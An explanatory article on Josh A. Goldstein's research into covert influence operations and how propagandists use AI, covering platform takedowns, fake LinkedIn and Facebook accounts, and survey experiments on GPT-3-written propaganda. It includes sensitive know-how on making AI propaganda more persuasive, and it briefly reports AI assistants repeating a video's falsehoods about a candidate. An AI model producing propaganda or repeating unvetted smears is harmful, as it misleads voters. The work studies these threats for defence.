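# Josh A. Goldstein: career and research on influence operations and AI

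## Education and career

Josh A. Goldstein is a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington, D.C. He studies covert propaganda on social media and how propagandists' use of AI changes it. Much of his work concerns language models, AI systems trained on text that write new text in response to a prompt. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he and his colleagues were already asking how propagandists might use these models. He has since checked such predictions against experiments and the fake accounts that researchers find.

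Propaganda is a useful test case for the wider argument about AI misuse because people were already producing it at scale before AI, so new campaigns can be compared with old ones. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, Goldstein's most regular co-author, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open the central question of whether the campaigns move public opinion. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the falsehoods to their users. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, analysed the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

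Two other Goldsteins work in or near this field and can be confused with Josh A. Goldstein. Joshua S. Goldstein, the subject of Literal's *Joshua S. Goldstein*, is a professor emeritus of international relations at American University, with a doctorate from MIT. Brett Goldstein studied documents from GoLaxy, a company at the centre of a 2025 scare over AI propaganda. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) features his research.

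### Overt and covert propaganda

Propaganda is information, true or false, designed to shape perceptions to further an actor's interest. The term "influence operation" is narrower and means a covert or deceptive effort to sway the opinions of a target audience. An ambassador who praises his government on social media is spreading propaganda but not running an influence operation, because anyone can see who he works for.

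The two cases differ in their channels. Overt channels, such as state broadcasters, openly belong to a state, while covert channels, such as networks of fake accounts whose owners pose as ordinary citizens, hide the link. States can also combine the two. In McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, an interview with both researchers, DiResta describes Russian state-linked outlets that embedded tweets in their stories as evidence, from journalists whom Russian troll factories had invented. In this practice, which DiResta calls information laundering, the state is in effect quoting itself, but readers see what looks like an independent witness backing up the outlet.

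Goldstein spent part of his doctorate on how to define influence operations. In the abstract of a talk he gave as a student, on the university's events site OxTalks, he argued that scholars of international security had neglected these operations and disagreed, mostly without noticing, about what the term covered. He proposed to build a definition from its component parts and to distinguish influence operations from related forms of statecraft. He thought the work mattered partly for practical reasons, since the operations are cheap and hard to deter, and the people who run them tend to exaggerate what they achieve. That tendency makes propagandists' own claims poor evidence of a threat. He also thought the subject could push his discipline towards a broader idea of state power.

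He drew evidence on new tactics from a dataset of 147 takedowns that Facebook and Twitter announced between 2018 and 2020. In a takedown, a platform removes a network of deceptive accounts and sometimes shares data with outside researchers.

### Harvard, Oxford and Stanford

Goldstein trained in international relations and has no technical degree. He earned an A.B. in Government, summa cum laude, from Harvard College. He then attended Oxford on a Clarendon Scholarship, a university-wide award for graduate students, and completed an MPhil in International Relations, with distinction, followed by a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD). Before he joined Stanford, he also helped with research and writing on international security at Harvard's Belfer Center, the Brookings Institution, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Department of Defense, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's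 online biography, *Josh A. Goldstein*.

In 2020, while still a doctoral student, Goldstein joined the first class of Morgenthau Fellows as a non-resident, according to the Notre Dame International Security Center's *Joshua Goldstein*. He was a predoctoral fellow at the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) in 2020–2021 and a postdoctoral fellow there in 2021–2022, completing his doctorate between the two posts. His thesis, *Foreign influence operations in the cyber age* (Goldstein, 2021), combined work on definitions with survey experiments on propaganda and secrecy. The library catalogue also lists J. Dill, very probably his supervisor.

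SIO, a research group that Stanford has since wound down, studied the abuse of online platforms. Its staff analysed networks of fake accounts that platforms had taken down, and published what they found. Goldstein investigated covert operations there and studied the effects of foreign interference on democracies. He also got an early look at language models, which he has worked on since, because SIO got research access to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. DiResta, who also worked there, told the McCourt School that the model's usefulness to propagandists quickly became clear. Misused slang or copied text had often exposed older fake accounts, and a language model could fix both faults cheaply.

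*This salesperson does not exist* (Goldstein and DiResta, 2022), one of his last Stanford projects, examined LinkedIn accounts with AI-generated profile photographs. It began when one of the two researchers received a sales pitch on LinkedIn in December 2021 from "Keenan Ramsey", who claimed to work for the communications company RingCentral. Her photograph showed an earring on only one ear and hair that dissolved into the background, both typical faults of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of AI system that then made most synthetic portraits. The researchers found the identical face on a website that offered such pictures. They found dozens more such faces among RingCentral's other supposed employees on LinkedIn, then followed LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" suggestions to more accounts. They stopped at 1,003 accounts, which together claimed at least 63 employers. When NPR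 journalist Shannon Bond asked New York University about Ramsey's degree, the university had no record of her.

These accounts were used to sell things and had no political purpose. But they relied on methods that researchers already knew from political campaigns: a made-up life history, an untraceable face, and in some cases an outside firm to run the accounts. The findings of *This salesperson does not exist* are fairly limited, as the researchers acknowledge in its notes. They stopped counting when they felt they had proof of the problem, so the total doesn't show how common such accounts were, and they did not test whether a fake salesperson sells more than a real one. They also expected their method to stop working, because it relied on flaws visible to the naked eye that better image generators would remove.

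### The CyberAI Project

Goldstein moved to CSET in or about September 2022, the date on his staff entry beside CSET's *The Coming Age of AI-Powered Propaganda* (2023). The LinkedIn study is broadly consistent with that date. The journal published it on September 15, 2022 with Stanford as his affiliation, but CSET already called him a research fellow in its undated notice of the study, *This salesperson does not exist*. He still held that post in October 2026, when he was one of seven staff listed on *CyberAI*, the web page of his CSET project.

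Staff at the CyberAI Project study the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, including how attackers and defenders might use AI in cyber operations, how AI tools for cybersecurity can fail, and how states compete over both technologies. The project's remaining subject is disinformation, which is a slightly odd fit because running a fake account does not require breaking into a system. Even within the project, Goldstein's subject is a minority interest. The three publications listed first on its page that October were about tracking AI chips, the careers of prizewinning scientists, and what a country gains from winning an AI race.

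Research at a policy centre such as CSET starts closer to a government decision than research at a university, where a group can take up a question because its field has not answered it, and other academics judge the answer. In the summer of 2022, CSET advertised for another fellow to help national security officials tell which AI trends were real (*Research Fellow*, 2022). That autumn, in a *Nature* piece that CSET summarised in its newsletter, Dewey Murdick, then the centre's director, complained that experts who get a hearing tend to start with their latest results. Officials, he said, need the "so what", meaning why the issue matters and why it matters more than the other problems they face. His example was the computer chip industry. Researchers had found the weak points in its supply chain decades earlier, but Congress spent billions on the problem only in 2022, after people had tied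 it to national and economic security. Murdick gave a few CSET analysts part of the credit.

At the end of that year, CSET told its supporters about proposals on export controls, webinars, and reports, including work forecasting how propagandists might misuse language models. Murdick testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee.

A researcher whose job is to explain why a threat matters has some reason to find that it does. Goldstein has partly guarded against this bias by continuing to publish in peer-reviewed journals. His CSET staff biography, *Josh A. Goldstein*, lists papers in the *Journal of Politics* and *PNAS Nexus* as well as articles for *Foreign Affairs* and *Lawfare*. The academic work includes experiments whose results could have contradicted him.

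### Collaborators

Goldstein did very little of this work alone. DiResta ran research at SIO when he was a fellow there and is now an associate research professor at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, so they are again at the same university. She wrote *Invisible Rulers*, a book on how influencers, algorithms and crowds shape public opinion. After the LinkedIn study, they wrote about AI-generated images on Facebook and about OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its own models. In October 2024, *Foreign Policy* published their article on American efforts to disrupt Russian operations, which CSET lists as *Russia’s Global Information Operations Have Grown Up* (2024). Their most theoretical piece is *Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era*, a *Security Studies* article on how states combine overt and covert channels.

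The other Stanford collaborators worked with Goldstein on one experiment, published in 2024, that tested whether GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda. Shelby Grossman, a political scientist and research scholar at SIO, had already written with Goldstein in 2021 about trends in takedowns. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, directed SIO. Michael Tomz is a Stanford political scientist known for survey experiments on foreign policy, and Jason Chao was the fifth author. The team suited the experiment because it combined knowledge of real propaganda with expertise in measuring its effect on readers.

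Goldstein began a report on language models and influence operations as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and finished it at Georgetown. He wrote it with DiResta, Matthew Gentzel, Katerina Sedova, CSET research analyst Micah Musser and Girish Sastry, who then worked at OpenAI. CSET published the report jointly with OpenAI and SIO in January 2023. Musser then examined the economics in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). In April 2023, Goldstein and Sastry wrote a shorter version of the report's argument for *Foreign Affairs*. They later wrote a framework for judging whether somebody will misuse a given AI system.

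His main collaborator at CSET has been Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow on the CyberAI Project. Their joint articles are for general readers. One, in *Lawfare*, covers the difficulty of spotting AI-written text in a disinformation campaign. Another, for the Brennan Center for Justice, is about the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest politician gets from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake.

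### Who hears the work

Goldstein has briefed officials across the US government, and the Stanford Internet Observatory lists the Departments of Defense and State among his audiences. He has also spoken to policy audiences in London, Brussels and Seoul. The *New York Times* and BBC News cited the 2023 report, and reporters regularly ask him to comment on subjects ranging from political campaigns to AI-generated spam on Facebook.

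Goldstein advises officials to stop treating each platform as a separate problem. If one company removes a network of fake accounts, he told the McCourt School, the operators move to a platform that is unwilling or unable to track them. He wants policymakers to fit their tools to each kind of channel and to support research inside and outside the companies. He could cite the American National Security Strategy of November 2025, which lists propaganda and influence operations among the things the country needs protection from. It is less clear whether the government still has the staff to act on such advice. Jackson opened a December 2026 interview, published in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), by remarking that Washington may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor these operations.

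## Investigations of real propaganda campaigns

Many of Goldstein's investigations at the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) began with a platform, often Twitter, taking down accounts. The platform gave SIO the accounts and their posts, sometimes well before it announced the takedown. Twitter announced one batch of takedowns on December 2, 2021, but SIO had held the data since September 11, according to SIO's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China*.

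The researchers then worked out whom the accounts impersonated, how they coordinated, what they posted, and whether anyone outside the network noticed. They also checked the platform's view of who was responsible. Twitter could see IP addresses, login patterns and devices, which might show that somebody was running a network from China. But as DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, these signals did not always reveal who that was or whether the Chinese government had ordered the work. Outside researchers lacked these signals but could follow a campaign across platforms, and they sometimes disagreed with the company. Twitter described a Venezuelan network in the December batch as one political spam operation, perhaps with paid participants. SIO thought it was closer to four or five separate groups and could not confirm any payments.

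By DiResta's count, SIO published more than 70 of these analyses between 2019 and 2024. They covered governments, militaries, political parties, PR firms and contractors linked to the Pentagon.

### Two campaigns with almost no audience

Goldstein is the first-listed author of SIO's report on the Thai army, *Cheerleading Without Fans* (Goldstein, Sinpeng and colleagues, 2020). The report examines 926 accounts that Twitter had attributed to the Royal Thai Army and that targeted Thailand's own citizens. The accounts posted 21,385 tweets, most of them in February 2020. They praised the army and attacked two opposition parties, Future Forward and Move Forward. When a soldier killed 30 people in Korat that month, the accounts tried to distance the army from him and praised its response.

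The accounts used crude methods. They replied in bulk to the army's public relations tweets with messages of support, and piled onto tweets from opposition accounts. Many had blank biographies and stolen profile pictures. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Cuba, the Internet Research Agency*, 684 of the 926 accounts had no followers, and the average tweet drew 0.26 engagements (likes, replies, retweets and quote tweets combined). The Bangkok Post reported in *Twitter takes down Thai army IO network* that the most popular account had 66 followers.

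This may be partly because the operation was so short. Most of the accounts were created in December 2019 or January 2020, and all but two had stopped tweeting by March 2. SIO believed that Twitter had caught them early, so the numbers don't indicate how the network would have done with another year to build a following.

The army's spokesman said that it never used fake accounts for its digital campaign, but Khaosod English's *Army Denies Twitter's Claim of Secret I.O. Campaign* (2020) cited well-publicised evidence that it did. The takedown did not end the practice. Citizen Lab's *How Thai Authorities Use Online Doxxing to Suppress Dissent* (2025) says that this operation seems to have failed, but that others continued against the pro-democracy protests. Fulcrum's *We Are Independent Trolls* estimates that there were up to 17,562 inauthentic Twitter accounts during the 2020 protests, about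 19 times as many as Twitter removed. If that estimate is roughly right, the 926 accounts Twitter removed were a small sample, and possibly an unusually clumsy one.

The second investigation, *One Topic, Two Networks* (DiResta, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), compared two networks that defended China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Twitter attributed the larger network to the Chinese government. SIO's dataset for that network contained 2,016 accounts and 31,269 tweets. The accounts mostly boosted articles from Chinese state media, often in English, and used English hashtags, probably to crowd out critics.

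The smaller network had 112 accounts, which posted 35,924 tweets and spread videos of Uyghurs describing how good their lives were. Of these accounts, 101 had few or no followers and stopped posting within days. Most of the tweets came from a handful of older accounts with established followings, which had posted about other things until somebody repurposed, bought or hacked them. Twitter attributed the network to Changyu Culture, a private company working for the regional government, and SIO believed this was the first time Twitter had tied a pro-China campaign to a private firm. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute say in *#StopXinjiangRumors* that they found the connection between accounts and a company under contract to the Xinjiang government.

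Goldstein and DiResta concluded in Foreign Policy's *China's Fake Twitter Accounts Are Tweeting Into the Void* that China's state-linked operations get very little engagement on Twitter. Some earlier evidence suggested that fake accounts can still spread Chinese propaganda. In May 2021 the Taipei Times (2021) carried an investigation by the Associated Press and Oxford University into fake accounts that inflated the engagement of Chinese diplomats. Because platforms' algorithms promote popular posts, a fake account with no readers can still help an ambassador's tweet reach real people. Timothy Graham, who studies social networks at Queensland University of Technology, thought that small nudges like this could have a massive effect over time.

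These findings are compatible because SIO measured the response to the fake accounts' own tweets, while the AP and Oxford looked at how fake accounts boosted other accounts' tweets. A takedown dataset can't really test Graham's conjecture about a slow shift in opinion, because engagement doesn't measure persuasion. People share posts they already agree with or find ridiculous, and they can change their minds without clicking on anything. Goldstein turned to survey experiments for evidence on persuasion.

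### Patterns across 147 takedowns

*How disinformation evolved in 2020*, which Goldstein wrote with Shelby Grossman for Brookings, looks for patterns across the 147 Facebook and Twitter takedowns. The platforms increasingly blamed a specific person, company or government, doing so in 47% of cases in 2018, 62% in 2019 and 76% in 2020.

The propagandists had also adapted. Researchers used to catch them by running reverse image searches on stolen profile photographs. At least seven of the networks removed in 2020 used AI-generated faces instead, which have no original photograph for a search to find. Some operators also changed their Twitter handles, which let them keep their followers while making their earlier tweets hard to trace.

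At least 15 of the 2020 operations came from private firms, usually in marketing or PR. Hiring a firm adds people who could expose the operation, but Goldstein and Grossman explain that it also gives the client plausible deniability. A platform can often trace accounts to a marketing firm but has no digital evidence of who hired it, and a government can blame the firm if it is caught. But the client may not get what it paid for. Accounts linked to one Saudi marketing firm tweeted long strings of hashtags that mixed attacks on Qatar with advertisements for a pest exterminator. These tweets might have made the hashtags trend and the firm look good, but they were unlikely to start a real conversation.

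Much of what these networks posted could not be disproved by fact-checkers. For example, Saudi-linked accounts posing as ordinary Libyans tweeted cartoons mocking Turkey and Qatar.

The dataset's main weakness is that it contains only operations that Facebook and Twitter discovered and chose to announce. The United States, the United Kingdom and Egypt were the most frequent foreign targets, but this ranking probably reflects, in part, where the companies and outside researchers looked hardest. The total may also be too high, because a network that came back or ran on both platforms could be counted twice. Brookings discloses that it receives money from Facebook and Twitter.

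Goldstein and Grossman left open how serious the threat was. They cited the Thai case as a clear tactical failure but added that citizens who come to believe such operations work may trust everything they read a little less. On this view, both a failed campaign and exaggerated reporting about it can do harm.

### The same tactics for profit

In their two studies of commercial deception, Goldstein and DiResta investigated on their own instead of waiting for a platform to provide data. They had little choice in the LinkedIn study, because the site offered researchers no convenient tool and published no detailed takedown reports.

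Goldstein and DiResta had picked out the 1,003 fake salespeople by eye, so they asked Sensity, a company with a detection model, to check the photographs. The researchers had not archived 28 of the accounts before they disappeared. Of the other 975 pictures, the model rated 968 as more than 90% likely to be AI-generated, including 900 it rated as more than 99.9% likely. The researchers could not audit the model, but they could compare its ratings with their own judgments.

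The operators put some effort into making the accounts look real. The accounts gave more than 83,000 likes in total and claimed degrees from over 250 universities, with New York University listed on 53 profiles. Days after the fake account "Keenan Ramsey" sent its pitch, a real RingCentral employee followed up, so the account had made the first contact on a human's behalf. One outside firm openly advertised sales leads from "AI-generated avatars". The researchers thought a business hiring such a firm might gain the same deniability as a government hiring trolls. They suggested that LinkedIn notify companies when someone claims to work for them and let the companies verify the claim.

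By 2024, image generators could produce much more than faces. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They searched for captions that recurred across Pages, such as "Made it with my own hands", followed links between Pages, and took tips from users who hunted for AI images as a hobby. After a few days, Facebook was recommending such images to the researchers unprompted. They identified images as AI-generated by visible errors, such as a third hand, and by long runs of pictures in one style.

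The Pages had a median of 81,000 followers. One picture of a kitchen, with slightly wrong stove knobs, got 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. An image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, got 209,000 reactions. Many commenters seemed not to realise that the pictures were AI-generated, and some congratulated a child on a painting when neither was real.

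Spam Pages used this attention to send people to websites full of advertisements, while scam Pages tried to sell products that did not exist or to collect personal details. A third group posted AI images in bulk but showed no clear signs of manipulation. Fifty of the Pages had changed their names, and some operators had evidently stolen their Pages. One had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. After it was renamed "Life Nature" in December 2023, it gained about 300,000 followers in a week, far more than its few posts could explain.

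DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook's recommendation algorithm is why these Pages did so much better than the Thai and Chinese accounts. Posts from sources that users had not chosen to follow rose from 8% of Feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in late 2023, so a Page could reach strangers without first gaining them as followers. The comparison is limited because it is much easier to get people to like posts about log cabins than posts about an army. But spammers often try a technique before propagandists do, so the researchers treat the Pages' success as an early warning.

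The sample is again skewed. Hand-checking misses operators careful enough to weed out the bad images, and nearly all the captions were in English. The researchers did not interview any Page owners, so their account of the motives is partly guesswork. Meta told them it had acted against inauthentic behaviour on the Pages and demoted the clickbait websites.

### Full-spectrum propaganda

A more basic limitation of the takedown reports is that each starts from a single platform's fake accounts. In *Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era*, Goldstein and DiResta sort a state's channels by whether they are overt or covert and broadcast or social. A state television channel is overt and broadcast, while an ambassador's account is overt and social. A news site that a government secretly controls is covert and broadcast, and Twitter accounts of fake citizens are covert and social.

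They call a campaign integrated when its channels cite one another directly, and parallel when a state uses several channels at the same time but independently. Their evidence includes leaked documents and case studies of the Chinese Communist Party and RIA FAN, a Russian state-backed news outlet.

Integrated campaigns allow two tactics that are hard to see from one channel alone. One is inauthentic amplification, in which fake accounts boost an openly state-run source, as the larger Xinjiang network did for Chinese state media. The other is deceptive sourcing, which DiResta also calls information laundering.

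RIA FAN is the example of deceptive sourcing. *In Bed with Embeds* (Grossman, DiResta and colleagues, 2021), an SIO report that Goldstein did not write, examined 50 accounts linked to earlier activity by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll factory. RIA FAN embedded many of their tweets in its articles as the views of people on the spot. Few of the tweets did well on Twitter, but the articles carried them to other readers, and even France 24, a French state-owned broadcaster, embedded one. This complicates the "tweeting into the void" verdict, because likes and retweets alone would have made this network look ineffective too.

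The grid also helps explain why removal so often fails to stop an operation. In the McCourt School interview, Goldstein calls the operators' moves between platforms "regulatory arbitrage" and says they often end up on niche platforms, encrypted apps or federated networks (independently run servers that exchange posts). He compares them to the extremists in Tamar Mitts's book *Safe Havens for Hate*, who migrate in the same way. He and Grossman had repeatedly seen Facebook and Twitter suspend fake news outlets whose Telegram channels kept operating as before. Removal still has some value, because the operators lose any audience they have built.

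Goldstein told the McCourt School that exposing propaganda can reduce trust in information generally, which some states want anyway, since they may be content for people to give up on a subject. This is a problem for anyone whose job is exposing propaganda, and he did not offer a solution.

### The end of SIO and the loss of data

In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* broke the news that SIO was winding down. Alex Stamos had left the previous November, Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, and others on the eight-person team were looking for work. The group would do no more research on elections.

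Critics welcomed the news. The Republican congressman Jim Jordan posted "Free speech wins again!", as Jackson reported in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (2024). The conservative Media Research Center, in NewsBusters' *ON THE RUN* (2024), accused SIO of being a left-wing tool for bullying platforms into suppressing dissent. Conservative groups had sued SIO and its researchers three times, alleging that they illegally colluded with the federal government to censor speech, according to the Platformer passage in the AoIR mailing list's *Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. Taibbi was more cautious in *A Rare Win for Free Speech* (2024), asking whether the win was illusory. By contrast, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the closure a victory for right-wing extremists in *The Destruction of a Research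 Group at Stanford* (2024).

Much of this dispute concerned the Election Integrity Partnership, which SIO started to track election rumours, rather than the takedown reports. In the takedown work, the platforms decided what to remove and SIO examined the results. DiResta, who helped run the partnership, says in 2020 the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what it sent. She says none of the tips asked for anyone's removal.

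Her figures are good evidence against the charge that officials dictated what platforms removed. But the partnership did give government offices a narrow route to platforms' moderators, so the figures will not satisfy critics who object to any such route.

The supply of data had shrunk before SIO closed. On October 26, 2022, Twitter released data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. Elon Musk bought the company the next day. SIO and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab still published their analysis on November 1, which found that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets (84%) had received no likes. DiResta writes that this kind of cooperation had become politically toxic within months. SIO later found that 81 China-linked accounts Meta had identified were still active on X, formerly Twitter.

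She gives an example from 2026 of what outsiders lost. X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, roughly 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy, including the effect of data centres on electricity prices. It gave no engagement figures and did not explain what the rest of the accounts were doing. Politicians soon talked as if 200,000 Chinese accounts had manufactured American opposition to data centres, though many Americans object to them for their own reasons. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. In June, OpenAI had exposed what looked like part of the same network and had also found no real reach outside the network. Under the old arrangement, outside researchers could have checked this in the data.

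Since moving to Georgetown, Goldstein has written about the threat reports that technology companies publish. CSET notes that he discussed Meta's discovery of five networks from Moldova, Iran, Lebanon and India in one article, and OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models in another, written with DiResta. Such reports are useful, but the companies decide how much of the evidence to release.

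## Survey experiments on propaganda and secrecy

Survey experiments measure persuasion more directly than likes and retweets do, because researchers show different material to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers. Goldstein used them in his three-paper Oxford thesis and later to study text written by AI.

### The Oxford thesis

The first paper is a conceptual one on how to define influence operations. It matters to anyone who counts fake accounts, because two researchers using different definitions will get different totals from the same data.

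Scholars of international relations have usually assumed that citizens take their views from politicians and other elites. In the second paper, Goldstein tests this assumption with experiments in more than one country on attitudes to a cyber-attack. He found that cues from elites did not have a significantly stronger effect than cues from the public. If people also listen to people like themselves, a foreign government could influence them by inventing ordinary Americans on Twitter, but it would need secrecy because the trick fails once readers know that these peers are foreign.

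The evidence doesn't quite show that. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of cue are equally strong. Researchers can also tell survey respondents what the public thinks, while Twitter users have to infer it from strangers. Most of the Thai army's fake accounts had no followers.

The third paper tests scholars' assumption that politicians gain plausible deniability by hiring private firms to spread disinformation. Goldstein's experiment suggests that they do. When an operation came from a country but did not implicate its government, the government could avoid a backlash and was no less effective at stirring paranoia or appearing omnipotent. So a network of fake accounts may still be useful to its sponsor after researchers expose it, if they can trace it only to a marketing firm.

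He also found that the country of origin mattered much more to Americans than the specifics of attribution. This is in slight tension with the first result, since a middleman gives a government only limited protection if people react mostly to the name of the country. It also suggests that the public may pay little attention to who within a country ran the accounts, which is the detail investigators work hardest to establish.

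### Misinformation and vaccination in Nigeria

The *Journal of Politics* article that CSET mentions in his biography is "Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation in Nigeria", which he wrote with Shelby Grossman and Meredith Startz. According to the abstract in *Peer-reviewed publications*, a web page listing Grossman's papers, they ran a panel survey early in the pandemic, using an existing sample of urban middle-class Nigerians. Many of these people did not use the internet, whereas most earlier evidence came from frequent internet users in rich Western countries. The study was not an experiment and did not examine propaganda.

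Opposition supporters and social media users were more likely to believe misinformation directed against the government, but not other kinds. The researchers were surprised to find that overall belief in misinformation was unrelated to willingness to get vaccinated several weeks later. Men were more likely to believe misinformation and also more willing to get vaccinated. A survey like this can't establish causation, but the results are a reason not to assume that people act on the false claims they believe.

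### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six short English articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Russian or Iranian state. One article claimed that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. The researchers had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic, giving it the original article's main point and some unrelated propaganda as a guide to style. They discarded drafts only for their length. They chose articles over tweets because language models usually did worse on longer texts, which made this a fairly hard test for GPT-3.

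The survey company Lucid recruited US adults in December 2021, and 8,221 remained after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes. Each respondent rated the main claims about four randomly chosen topics without reading anything about them, then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims as well. People who had not read about drones could therefore serve as the comparison group for people who had. The team preregistered the design and analysis before collecting the data, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

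The table gives the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with an article's main claim, averaged over the six topics.

| What respondents read | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written input | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better-written input and only the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

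The original propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and GPT-3's articles raised it by 19.1. The effects were fairly consistent across demographic groups, political views and news habits. Most of GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals, but a few poor ones, including two of the three on the border wall, lowered the average.

The other three results simulate a propagandist who does some of the work. For the 45.6% figure, a person read GPT-3's articles and removed the two that never made the intended claim. The remaining 1.8-point gap is not statistically significant. The comparison seems fair, since any propagandist who reads English would also remove such articles, and reading 18 short articles takes less than an hour.

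The 46.4% figure reflects edits that a fluent English speaker could make to the prompt before GPT-3 writes anything. The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, so the researchers corrected the examples they gave GPT-3 and stated the main point in plain English. Again, the difference from the original propaganda was not significant. A foreign government may therefore need one good English speaker where it once needed a team, although the experiment didn't measure labour or cost.

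Only the 52.7% figure beats the original propaganda, and it is the least well supported result. Tom Stafford, in a review also titled *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, points out that dropping the articles that did badly necessarily raises the average. Even among three equally good articles, one would come top by luck. As Goldstein and colleagues suggest, a propagandist could test drafts on a crowd first and keep the best. But to show that this works, the researchers would need to choose the best articles with one group of readers and measure their persuasiveness with another. A fair comparison would probably also give the human propagandists three attempts.

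Stafford thought the researchers didn't make much of this comparison, and in the paper they didn't. But in September 2024 they published a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* One of its key takeaways is that AI articles with human help were "just as persuasive or even more persuasive" than the real ones. Officials who read only the brief would not learn how weak the evidence is for "even more persuasive."

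### What the experiment can support

Stafford gave the study "a gold star" for rigour, citing the published data, code and materials, and was 90% sure that he would get the same result if he repeated it. But he questions what the result means. Respondents read an article that made a claim, then immediately rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale, in a survey they had little stake in. Someone with no strong view might reasonably reply that they supposed the claim might be true, having just read it. Stafford doubts that many respondents would bet on these beliefs or change their vote because of them.

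This is a serious problem for the claim that propaganda nearly doubled agreement, but less of one for the comparison between GPT-3 and human propagandists, because readers of both kinds of article were under the same pressure to go along with what they had read. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that AI can replace human propagandists than that propaganda by either can change a country's opinions.

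Goldstein and colleagues raised another objection to their own study. They had decided what each article's main point was, which was sometimes difficult because an article made several, and then gave GPT-3 that point and measured agreement with it. If they had misread the original, the comparison would have unfairly favored GPT-3. To check, they asked respondents whether the articles seemed trustworthy, factual and well written, and whether the author's first language was English. GPT-3's articles did as well as the originals or better on every measure. The researchers acknowledge that this was a low standard, since only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy. The check is good evidence that GPT-3's text could pass among existing propaganda, but it only partly answers the objection, because an article can be well written and still argue for something other than the chosen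 thesis.

Respondents also had to read the articles. Outside a survey, most people never see a given piece of propaganda, and those who do can scroll past it. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found that exposure to Russian accounts during the 2016 US election did not change people's attitudes or votes, though the campaign may have had other consequences.

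The model was already old when the paper came out in 2024, and it is now long obsolete. Goldstein and colleagues argue that their figures may be a lower bound, because later models should write at least as well and a propagandist could show people many articles that make the same point in different words. This is convincing as a comparison of AI with human writers. It doesn't follow that 19.1 points is a lower bound on the effect of AI propaganda in the world, where readers can ignore it, forget it, or hear the other side.

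Stafford expected AI to do harm less through persuasive text than through false identities, communities and narratives. Despite their apparent disagreement with him, the researchers had raised a similar concern. They had suggested that propagandists who save money on writing could spend it on credible fake accounts and news websites, and that defenders should get better at detecting these, whether a person or an AI writes the text.

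### A Russian-backed site that adopted AI

A fake American news site called DC Weekly later provided evidence from a real campaign. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. The site had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media.

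Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, made use of a change in how the site produced its articles. Until September 20, 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using AI to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. They carelessly published some of the model's notes, one of which named GPT-3, the model in Goldstein's experiment. Other notes showed that the operators wanted a cynical tone about NATO and the US government and also used AI to score stories for importance.

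The researchers analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busy period earlier in the year. The researchers left the two quiet months just before the switch out of the comparison. Including them would have made the increase look larger.

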